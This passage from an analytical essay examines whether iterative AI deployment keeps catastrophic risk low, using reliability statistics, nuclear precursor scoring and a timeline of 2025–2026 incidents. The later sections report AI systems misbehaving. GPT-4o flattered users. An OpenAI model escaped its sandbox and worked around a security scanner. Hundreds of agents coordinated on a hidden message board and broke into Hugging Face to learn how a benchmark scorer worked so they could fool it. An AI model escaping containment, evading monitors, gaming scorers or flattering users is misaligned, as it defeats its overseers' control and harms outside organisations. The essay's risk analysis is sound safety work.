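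Neither g nor c need be constant. Developers may find the easy faults first, or AI systems may speed up safety research and capability research by different amounts. Suppose developers removed 50% of the hazard between steps at first but only 20% after the eleventh step. The per-step risk would fall to about 0.006% and then start to climb. The total risk over 40 steps would be about 7%. Roughly four fifths of it would fall in the last ten steps, so early success at fixing faults would have delayed most of the risk without making the later steps safe.

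The correction rate also includes only repairs that developers make before the next step and that still work on the next system. If developers take several steps to discover a fault, its hazard keeps growing during those steps.

### Steps without end

AI development has no obvious last step, so it is natural to ask what would keep the total below 100% if the steps never stopped. For independent steps, each with a risk below 100%, the condition is that the per-step risks add up to a finite number. The chance of surviving a long series of small risks is close to e^(−H), where H is the sum of the risks. If H has a limit, the chance of survival stays above zero. If H grows without limit, the chance of survival goes to zero. (A fault shared between steps changes the risk at each of them, so the risks to add up are then the ones that remain given survival so far.)

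A risk that falls by the same factor at every step, as in the 50% case above, meets the condition, but one that falls more slowly may not. If the risk at the nth step is proportional to 1/n, the sum grows without limit, because in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., the third and fourth terms add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. If the risk is proportional to 1/n², the sum is finite, and a first-step risk of 0.1% leads to a total of only about 0.16%.

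Even if the risk of the nth release falls faster than 1/n, the total can still grow without limit. For example, the sequence 1/(n log n), starting at n = 2, falls faster than 1/n, but its sum has no limit. The proof uses logarithms to base 2 and groups the terms into blocks that double in length. The block running from just after 2^k to 2^(k+1) contains 2^k terms, each at least 1/(2^(k+1) · (k+1)), so the block's sum is at least 1/(2(k+1)). The blocks therefore add up to at least half of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which has no limit. A risk proportional to 1/n^1.1 does have a finite sum.

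The condition matters less in practice than it may seem. If the risk per release started at 0.1% and fell as 1/n, the total risk would be about 0.45% after 50 releases and 0.75% after 1,000. It would approach 100% only after far more releases than anyone could make. A finite sum can also be large, so it doesn't guarantee a low risk.

The series may also end. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) counts danger only until AI outdoes top experts, because it assumes that a system still under control at that point could help align its successors. If the danger does end there, developers can survive a rising risk as long as it starts low enough and few steps remain. Anyone who relies on this argument needs a reason to think the series will end before the risk gets large.

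A new model may have faults that the old one didn't, which nobody could have fixed earlier. This is more worrying than risks that fall as 1/n, and the formula for r leaves such faults out because it assumes that all of a new model's danger is proportional to the old model's. There is some evidence of them in weaker models. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to find prompts that made Google's Gemma models give harmful answers. When he replayed the successful attacks on other generations of Gemma, they worked only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. The search had tailored the attacks to one model, which may explain part of the drop, but each generation does seem to have had many weaknesses of its own.

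Suppose that each step adds 0.01% of new risk, while the old risk still shrinks by a quarter each time. The per-step risk then falls from 0.1% towards a floor of 0.04%. The total after 50 steps is about 2.2%, more than five times the 0.4% in the table, and it keeps rising. For the total to level off, developers would have to make new faults rarer or less dangerous as well as remove old ones.

### What can be measured

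The number of steps is the easiest input to measure, once someone has defined a step. Companies partly control how many more there will be, since they can release less often.

Nobody can directly observe the first-step risk, p₀, because it is the probability of something that has never happened. The total risk rises almost in proportion to p₀. With g at 1.5 and c at 50%, raising p₀ from 0.1% to 1% would raise the total from 0.4% to about 4%. Someone who thinks the next release is already dangerous therefore can't justify a low estimate, even with an excellent correction loop.

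A developer can partly measure the correction rate by counting known faults and how many of them it has fixed. But c is a share of the whole hazard, including faults that nobody has found, and one unfixed fault may be more dangerous than a hundred fixed ones. Records of repair times help to show whether developers are able to correct faults quickly, but they don't measure c. Gan points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, although every proposal to gain time for safety relies on it.

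Researchers can estimate some of the inputs to g by running the same tests on successive models, though these tests measure bad behaviour rather than catastrophe. The total risk rises with g and falls with c. Every added step also raises it, by an amount that depends on r. If r is well below 1, later steps add almost nothing, but if r is above 1, most of the danger lies in the steps still to come, and the record so far covers only the safer part of the series.

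### Whether better models are also safer

An optimist can reply that g may be below 1. More capable models understand instructions better, notice more of the consequences of what they do, and may be easier to train to behave well. If the risk fell by a tenth at each step without any correction, a 0.1% risk at the first step would add up to at most 1% over all steps, and correcting faults would lower the total further.

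Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that newer models behave better. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models continue misbehaving when they take over a task in which earlier steps, written in their name, were misaligned. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, avoided continuing the misbehaviour about 58% of the time, compared with about 94% for GPT-5.2. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 on most measures of alignment and took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions.

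But g describes what would happen if nobody fixed anything, so improvements from better safety training belong to c. In the prefill tests, a model's release date predicted its behaviour better than its size did. The small Claude 4.5 Haiku did better than the larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet, probably because its safety training was more recent. This is encouraging evidence about correction, but it gives little support to the idea that greater capability makes models safer by itself.

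A better test of g would compare models that differ in capability but had similar training. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) comes close by comparing larger and smaller models from the same families under pressure to meet a performance target. In some cases the larger model cheated to meet the target where the smaller one had behaved well, but in Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family the larger model was markedly safer. Greater capability seemed to strengthen whichever priority already dominated the model's plan, meeting the target or following the rule. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models choose dangerous actions, likewise found only a weak relation between general capability and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models tested, was among the worst, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly capable, did much better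 than most.

Results from successive releases are just as mixed. Mitra's attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. He ran only three searches per model and claims no statistical significance, but the rates did not fall steadily. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases from four model families. Between the earlier and later releases, the success rate of attempts to get harmful answers rose by 8% for the GPT models and 10% for the Claude models, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. These figures already reflect whatever safety work the companies did between releases, so they are closer to r than to g. They also concern harmful answers to users, which may have little to do with the risk of losing control of AI.

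Even if models became no more inclined to misbehave, g could exceed 1. According to Anthropic's assessment, for a model to cause harm through its own misconduct, it must attempt a harmful action and the attempt must succeed. A more capable model may make fewer attempts but succeed at a larger share of them. If it makes half as many attempts and each is three times as likely to succeed, the risk rises by half. People are also likely to give a capable model more freedom and check its work less.

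Anthropic thought something like this had happened with Mythos Preview. It considered the model its best aligned so far but still judged it riskier than any earlier model because of what it could do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reproduces the company's comparison with a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would because the seasoned guide takes them up more difficult mountains.

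Anthropic's risk ratings give a rough idea of r. In February 2026 the company rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In April it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. By July the rating for Claude Opus 5 was very low but still higher than for models released before Mythos Preview, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*. By Anthropic's assessment, r was above 1 between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, even though the company had improved both the model's alignment and its monitoring. Without those corrections the risk would have grown faster still, so g was also above 1.

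Anthropic concluded that maintaining its safeguards would not be enough and that it had to "accelerate our progress on risk mitigations". Under the formula, a constant correction rate is enough if it is above the threshold and g stays the same. But a developer whose models are getting riskier is below the threshold and has to correct faults faster or slow the growth in capability. The ratings don't show how far below it is, because "very low" could describe a risk of one in a thousand or one in a million.

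## What a clean record and small failures reveal about large ones

No AI system has caused a catastrophe so far, and developers have found and repaired many small failures. People who expect iterative deployment to keep the risk low can cite both facts as evidence. The absence of catastrophe is much weaker evidence than it looks. Small failures can be better evidence, but only if they are related to the large failures people fear.

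### What fifty clean releases show

After n clean releases, statisticians often set an upper limit on the risk p per release at the value that gives such a record a 5% chance, (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Any higher risk would be hard to square with the record. The limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication in some operation and may conclude too readily that there is no risk of one.

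After 50 releases without a catastrophe, the upper limit on the chance of one is about 6% per release, at 95% confidence. To keep the total chance over 50 releases under 1%, the limit would have to fall to 0.02% per release, which would take 15,000 clean releases. At seven releases a year, that would take more than 2,000 years.

The 6% is only an upper limit, and the true risk may be far lower, but a clean record does little to distinguish one low risk from another. The chance of getting through 50 releases without a catastrophe is 61% if the true risk per release is 1%, and 99% if it is 0.02%. Someone who began by thinking these two risks equally likely should therefore end up favouring the lower one by only about 62% to 38%. Yet the chance of a catastrophe over the next 50 releases would be 1% at the lower risk and almost 40% at the higher one.

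Counting conversations instead of releases gives a much larger n but no more reassurance. After a billion conversations without a catastrophe, the limit is three in a billion per conversation. At that rate, the next billion conversations would carry a 95% chance of catastrophe, because 1 − e^(−3) is 0.95. Whatever the unit, a clean record alone cannot rule out a high risk over a future period of the same length.

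Many past releases probably shouldn't count as evidence at all. GPT-2 could not have caused a catastrophe whatever OpenAI did, and the same is presumably true of most later models. Models that weak would have been harmless whether or not their developers were good at correcting faults, so we can learn little about correction from their record. And if the feared outcome is extinction, anyone who checks the record will find it clean, because nobody would be alive to check it otherwise. Philosophers disagree about how far this weakens the evidence.

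None of this means that the risk is near 6%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in further calculations. They recommend combining the record with everything one already knows about the danger. This is good advice for AI too, but it makes the estimate depend mostly on that prior knowledge. A person who puts the risk per release at 0.02% after 50 clean releases must already have had reasons to think it was about that low.

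### Why testing cannot establish very low risk

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as the one for civil airliners, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. A limit this strict is reasonable, because a critical system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

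They asked what an engineer should believe about a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. Using a standard mathematical way to represent complete ignorance about its failure rate beforehand, they found that the chance of its running for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t + t₀)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion, or about 114,000 years.

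An engineer usually knows something about a program before testing it, but this helps less than one might hope. Suppose the engineer wants to show that a program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but has time to test it for only a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that the engineer essentially has to believe the program is that reliable before the test starts, and added that this belief needs its own scientific foundation.

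The same difficulty arises for a company that argues its process must be sound because all its releases have gone well. For someone who starts with no knowledge of the success rate, the expected chance that the next release succeeds after n successes in n releases is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 50 clean releases, that is 51/52, which leaves a 1.9% risk of failure at the next one. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this formula was probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

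They also discussed a practice very close to iterative deployment. Engineers often build trust in a machine by changing it only a little in each generation, typically in the parts that proved weak, and then operating it long enough to build up a convincing record. Over many generations, an ordinary product could become extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this would work for complex software, because a repair can introduce a new fault. In some large systems with a long history of repairs, the next repair was as likely to make the software worse as better. They concluded that gradual development is clearly desirable where feasible but does not solve the general problem. AI developers are further than most from the conditions of small changes and long operation, since a new leading model may differ greatly from the last one and typically keeps the lead for only about seven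 weeks.

Testing and repair also bring diminishing returns. In one command and control system, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of running. This is a reason to expect an AI developer's correction rate to fall over time, as in the earlier example where most of the risk came late.

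### A limit on the faults that remain

Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, of the London firm Adelard, reached a more hopeful result. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), they showed how to put an upper limit on a program's failure rate without knowing how often each of its faults causes a failure.

Suppose that a fault causes failures at an average rate λ, and that developers remove it as soon as it causes one. The chance that it is still there after time t is the chance that it has caused no failure yet, which is e^(−λt). Its expected contribution to the program's failure rate at time t is therefore

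λ · e^(−λt)

If λ is high, the fault would cause frequent failures, but developers have almost certainly found and removed it by then. If λ is very low, the fault is probably still there but hardly ever does anything. The worst case lies in between. The derivative with respect to λ is e^(−λt)(1 − λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t. Substituting this value gives the largest contribution a fault can make:

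1/(e·t)

Here e is about 2.718. If the program started with N faults, they contribute at most N/(e·t) between them.

For example, suppose a program started with 20 faults and has run for 100,000 hours. On average, it should fail at most 20 ÷ (2.718 × 100,000) = 0.000074 times an hour, or about once in 13,600 hours. This limit holds however often each fault causes a failure, and doubling the running time halves it.

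The limit is an average over faults that may or may not have survived. A fault known to have survived still causes failures at its own rate λ, which may be higher than 1/(e·t). If a fault's first failure would be the catastrophe itself, developers could not remove it afterwards, and anyone looking back knows that this failure hasn't happened yet. Bishop and Bloomfield's result therefore covers only faults that cause recoverable failures. It can support a low estimate of catastrophic risk only if the dangerous faults cause smaller failures first.

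AI companies can run a million copies of a model at once, so they can accumulate hours of use much faster than an airline can. With 20 faults, they could bring the limit down to one failure per billion hours in about ten months. But a million copies that each failed at that rate would still produce about nine failures a year. Bishop (2002) gives a version of the limit that counts tests instead of hours, N/(e·T) after T tests. If each release counts as one test, bringing the limit down to 0.02% would take about 1,840 releases, even for a single fault.

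The calculation also assumes that each fault's failure rate stays constant, which requires people to keep using the program in the same way. It assumes that developers remove each fault at its first failure and that removing it does not affect the other faults.

Bishop and Bloomfield worked out what happens when these assumptions fail. If people use the program in a new way, its running time in that use starts from zero, and the limit rises again. In one telephone switching system, failures became more frequent again after long use, apparently because new sites had set it up differently. If developers need three failures to diagnose each fault, the limit is three times higher. A bad repair can add a new fault that has had no testing. The original limit still roughly applies, but only once the program has run for much longer than the interval between such disturbances.

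AI models rarely stay in one use for that long, and a more capable model also brings new uses that can make a harmless fault dangerous. For example, a chatbot that tends to take any access it can get will do no damage while there is none to take. If the company then gives the chatbot's successor control of some servers, the fault starts to cause failures, and millions of hours of earlier conversation are no evidence about the new role. Repairs are also less precise than in ordinary software. An engineer can correct one line of code and leave the rest alone, but retraining a model changes parameters throughout it and may disturb behaviour that was fine before.

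### Small accidents and large ones

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the Travelers insurance company, made the best-known attempt to link small accidents to large ones. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 would cause no injury, 29 would cause minor injuries and one would cause a major injury. Many safety managers pictured this as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

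If AI failures followed such a pattern, the case for iterative deployment would be strong. Developers would see hundreds of minor failures for every serious one, and could prevent the serious ones by working on the minor ones.

Fred Manuele, a safety engineer who reviewed Heinrich's work decades later, could not find the records behind the ratio, so nobody can check it. A more important criticism is that minor and major accidents often have different causes. Factory workers cut their hands and slip on wet floors, while chemical plants explode because somebody overfilled a vessel or let a reaction run out of control. A company could halve its injuries by handing out gloves and better boots without making an explosion any less likely. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) discusses workplace safety separately from product and system safety, and gives each its own history. Heinrich was writing about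 accidents of the same kind, for which a steady ratio is plausible. People go wrong when they add up accidents of every kind and expect the total to predict the worst ones.

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery shows that a good record on small accidents can hide the risk of a large one. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit there overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The refinery's injury rates had looked good, but its process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, was poor. A panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, later found that BP had taken improving injury rates as a sign that its process safety was acceptable.

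Better warnings were available. The US Chemical Safety Board found that there had been eight serious releases of flammable material from the same vent stack in the previous decade or so, and that the liquid in the tower had risen too high during most startups. BP had not investigated these events, and the injury statistics left them out. AI developers face a similar choice about what to count. A falling rate of rude or false answers may have as little to do with the risk of losing control of AI as slips and falls did with the explosion.

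Investigators nearly always find warnings after a disaster, and hindsight makes them look clearer than they were. To find out whether a certain kind of small failure predicts large ones, we would have to compare industrial plants that exploded with similar plants that did not. We can't make that comparison for AI because there have been no AI catastrophes, so we have to infer any link between small and large failures from an understanding of how one could lead to the other.

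### How nuclear regulators score near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tried to work out the link between small failures and large ones for reactors. In 1978, a review committee recommended that it analyse potentially significant accident precursors, and the accident at Three Mile Island the next year strengthened the case. In the resulting programme, described in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts calculate how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core.

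Regulations require plants to report certain events, and analysts first screen out those that clearly matter little. They assess the rest with a computer model of the particular plant, built from event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of outside power, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail, until each branch ends in a safe state or core damage. A fault tree works backwards from one system's failure to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The analysts treat whatever went wrong as certain, keep the model's probabilities for everything else, and recalculate the chance of core damage.

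If a disturbance occurred, analysts calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage. If equipment was out of order but no disturbance occurred, they calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage over that period. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if the figure is at least one in a million, although some disturbances have to meet a higher threshold. It calls a precursor significant if the figure is at least one in a thousand.

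As an example with invented numbers, suppose a plant loses outside power and has two diesel generators, each with an independent 1% chance of failing to start. If both fail, there is a 10% chance that the crew will not restore power in time. The probability of core damage is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 100,000. If one generator was already broken, the probability rises to 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The second event is a hundred times as dangerous, but if the core is undamaged in both, they look the same in a simple count of accidents.

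Real events vary at least as much. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers 165 event reports from 2024. Analysts studied 24 of them after an initial screening and classed nine as precursors. An inspection finding led to a tenth, for which the plant had issued no report. Between 2015 and 2024 the NRC identified 74 precursors. Two of them, both involving a loss of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so preventing the other 72 would have removed only about a third of it.

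Scores can also show that a danger persists after people think they have fixed it. In June 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its main supply of feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor. An operator then cut off the emergency supply by mistake, and a relief valve failed to close properly. The crew recovered before the core was damaged, but the NRC put the probability of core damage at about 1%. The accident at Three Mile Island six years earlier had also combined a loss of feedwater with a relief valve that stuck open. A regulator who counted only damaged cores would have seen a clean record since 1979, but the precursor analysis showed that a similar sequence could still happen.

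The scores are only as reliable as the models behind them. Most of the NRC's plant models leave out fires and floods inside the plant, which analysts have to judge separately. Plants also don't usually file a report when one of several parallel safety systems fails, so some dangerous combinations of failures may go unnoticed. But each analysis gives the NRC a chance to correct its models, and the plant's owner can challenge the assumptions. Almost nobody can say from experience how often reactor cores melt, so the programme replaces that question with smaller ones about pumps, valves and operators, for which there is plenty of data.

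### What an AI version would need

Scoring AI failures in this way would require a model of how a small failure could lead to a catastrophe. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of its test environment and staff stop it an hour later. Analysts would have to estimate how likely it was that the agent would otherwise have tried to copy itself or obtain money, that monitoring would have missed it, that staff could not have shut it down, and that no other company or government could have contained it. Each estimate would have to assume that the earlier safeguards had already failed.

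Carlsmith's six-part argument is already a rough event tree. He gave his last two claims probabilities of 40% and 95%, so if power-seeking AI systems caused a trillion dollars of damage, the chance of existential catastrophe would be 38% by his figures. This corresponds to the NRC's probability of core damage after a disturbance. But his tree has no branches for smaller events, so we can't use it to score an agent that escapes for an hour and does a few thousand dollars of damage.

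Some researchers start from possible catastrophes and work out how they might happen. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) traces chains forwards from what a system can do and backwards from a harm. In one example, a system with advanced reasoning exploits a security weakness and disrupts critical infrastructure, which harms society. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a *bow-tie* diagram, which joins a fault tree and an event tree at one critical event. In its example, that event is humans losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. The possible causes include rapid self-improvement and a model that only pretends to be aligned, and the barriers include adversarial testing, limits on computing power and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings.

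Other work starts from failures that have already happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) offers a framework for tracing an agent's failure to how it was designed and developed and to its circumstances, such as the tools it had. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a 2024 demonstration in which Mylius used language models to infer possible causes from incident reports and arrange them in fault trees. The paper also says that incident analysis "remains nascent in AI safety".

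An AI precursor programme would have to join these two efforts, so that analysts could place an incident on a path to catastrophe and estimate the probability of the remaining steps. This would be difficult because, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), people often dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters. Nuclear engineers who disagree about a probability can still agree on how a core melts, but AI researchers may disagree about whether a model that cheats on a programming test is on the path to catastrophe at all.

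AI systems also change much faster than reactors. A plant keeps roughly the same design for decades, so a model of it stays useful, but a company may replace its leading AI system within months. And a capable AI might look for ways around its safeguards or hide its faults from the people testing it, which a reactor's pumps and valves cannot do. The chance that a safeguard fails would then depend on the AI it is meant to contain, so past failure rates alone would not be enough to estimate it.

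Even a poor model could help developers rank incidents. An agent that got past three of four safeguards came closer to disaster than one that got past only the first, whatever the exact probabilities, provided that both could have caused the same kind of harm. Producing a number that could justify a low estimate of catastrophe is much harder. Suppose four safeguards remain and the failure probability of each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If all four were wrong by that much in the same direction, the combined probability would be 81 times too high or too low. An incident that analysts scored at one in 10,000 might have had a 0.8% chance of ending in catastrophe.

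### Which small failures count

For a small failure to support the claim that learning from release prevents catastrophe, it must share a cause with a possible catastrophe, and the repair must remove that cause. Preventing falls at Texas City would not have supported the claim, because falls and explosions had different causes. The earlier high liquid levels in the tower shared a cause with the explosion, but BP did not remove that cause, which was evidence that the refinery was not learning from its failures.

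Suppose an AI agent switches off a monitoring program because it slows down a task. This plausibly shares a cause with a loss of human control, namely a readiness to remove oversight that gets in the way. The developer could prevent a repeat by stopping the agent from switching off that program, but the agent would be just as ready to remove other oversight. The developer could instead try to change the training that made the agent behave this way.

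A developer can check whether a repair has fixed the cause of a failure or only a symptom. Before making the repair, it can write down what it thinks the cause is and which other failures should disappear if it is right. It can then test the agent in situations the repair did not target, such as a task in which a human reviewer, not a program, causes the delay. If the agent bypasses the reviewer, the repair has fixed only a symptom. If it doesn't, the repair has probably fixed the cause, although an agent that recognises tests could behave the same way.

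Counting repairs without this check can make the correction rate look much higher than it is. Suppose a developer receives 100 reports of failures and closes 90 of them. Only ten of the 100 failures share a cause with a possible catastrophe, and the developer has removed that cause in four cases. Its recorded correction rate is 90%, but its rate for the failures that matter for catastrophe is only 40%. Assume, as before, that risk would otherwise grow by half with each release, and that the ten faults are equally dangerous and represent the whole hazard. A rate of 40% is then only a little above the one third needed to stop the risk from rising, whereas 90% would be far above it.

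People can also disagree about whether a failure meets the test, because nobody has seen the catastrophe it is supposed to share a cause with. If a developer fixes a case of deception, someone who expects AI to escape human control by deceiving people will take the fix as important evidence, but someone who expects the main danger to be a terrorist with a stolen model will not, however good the fix is.

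## How quickly failures have been found, and whether the fixes held

AI companies published the dates of several failures in 2025 and 2026. We can use these dates to work out how long each failure went unnoticed and, in some cases, whether the repair lasted. The *detection lag* is the time between when a fault appears and when someone who can fix it discovers it. Disclosure is a separate event, because a developer can start on a repair once its own staff know about a fault, but other companies can't learn from it until the developer tells them.

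### Six failures and their dates

| Failure | Start | Discovery | Disclosure | Repair | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters its users | 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April | 29 April | OpenAI began restoring the old version on 28 April | Rarer in GPT-5, but still present |
| OpenAI's long-running internal model ignores its limits | Before July 2026 | During monitored internal use | 20 July 2026 | Pause, new tests, more training, new monitoring | Nothing serious in the first weeks, according to OpenAI |
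| OpenAI agents gain access to a Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | To the US government on 10 September, to the public later that month | Training pause in September | Not known |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026, after warning signs from May | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Tests stopped, research systems rebuilt, monitoring extended | Another model reached the internet on 20 September |
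| Anthropic models breach outside organisations during tests | April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July | External hacking tests halted | Anthropic disclosed another case in September |
| An OpenAI model in training reaches the internet | 20 September 2026 | Within 15 minutes | By 25 September | Training pause until 1 October, stronger containment | Not known |

OpenAI dealt with the GPT-4o failure within days. An update to the model, which then powered ChatGPT, had made it flatter people and agree with their bad ideas. Users complained at once, and OpenAI only had to restore the previous version. But OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before the release. The company had no pre-release test for flattery, and it went ahead because its standard tests looked good and the users who tried the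 update seemed to like it.

People notice flattery because it happens in front of them. The other failures involved agents working in the background, and some took much longer to be discovered or disclosed. OpenAI learned that its agents had accessed a Medicare portal (Medicare is the US health insurance programme for older people) at least six weeks after it happened, and told the government after 84 days. Anthropic disclosed its test breaches three to four months after the earliest one. *Sept 2026 update* (2026), by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, says that models from Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems because someone had accidentally left them outside a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment.

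The leading AI model changes about every seven weeks, so delays of this length can span one or two changes. A developer may have trained its next model, with the same fault, before anyone knows the fault exists.

### The long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff limited access to a model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped and reported back when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions were to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and published the results on GitHub. In another case it tried to recover other systems' private solutions and worked around a security scanner that got in its way.

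OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session, because a series of actions that each look acceptable can have a combined result nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user to review it.

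OpenAI tested the fix by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the following weeks.

By OpenAI's account, staff noticed a fault during limited use and the company fixed it before giving more people access, which is how defenders of iterative deployment say the process should work. But the check on the fix used the same failures that the developers had built the safeguards around, so it was less demanding than it sounds. One of the misses OpenAI called minor was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It did no harm because it timed out. The NRC's analysts would have asked how likely the command was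 to run and what would have happened next.

The staff may also have seen only some of the escapes. Mowshowitz noticed that the known ones came to light largely because the model was escaping to report finished work. Escapes for other reasons might have gone unnoticed. OpenAI also could not fully undo what the model had done. It quickly withdrew the GitHub submission, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. That did no damage, but a model could publish something more dangerous in the same way.

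### What OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day that it traced a much worse failure to its own agents. From 11 to 13 July, the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing its models on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full hacking ability. It relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

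METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

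The message board and the escapes to the internet had both begun in May, during training. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an agent received a task on 8 May that was unintentionally impossible, because it required online files and the agent had no internet access. The agent attacked an internal software service to try to get online, but failed. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a file, used the same service to leave a note asking other agents for it. Others found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around then an OpenAI team saw both the messages and the forbidden access.

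On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the software service, which stopped working. The next day, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

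The fix held for less than two days. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. They had a new message board by that afternoon.

The earlier sightings did not prevent the break-in partly because the people who could have ordered a proper repair did not hear about them. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders had identified it in June, but OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the board or its significance. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first note and the rebuild.

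The repair also closed the agents' known routes out of the sandbox but did not make them less likely to look for others. OpenAI later searched its training records and found that the model mainly responsible had probed its surroundings increasingly often during part of its training. Training had rewarded some of this probing, which reinforced it. The agents that set up the new message board came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board existed. The slow discovery had given training time to make the fault worse, and by July rebuilding one service could not remove what the model had learned.

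OpenAI's models also kept receiving impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved any of the same 198 tasks out of ExploitGym's 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The trouble in May had also started with agents that could not complete their tasks but kept trying. The May events were therefore precursors of the break-in, and OpenAI's fix did not remove the cause they shared.

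OpenAI trains models on an enormous number of tasks, so a stray note asking for a file could easily have seemed trivial. The outage is harder to excuse, because the company restarted its hacking tests two days after responders found that an internal system was under someone else's control. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, contained it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to a separate attack by agents on its own research systems, and responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the agents to the intrusion there, which had begun nine days earlier. According to Metz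 and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, the agents did much of their work within 13 hours, so a developer that takes days to notice such an attack would be too late to interrupt much of it.

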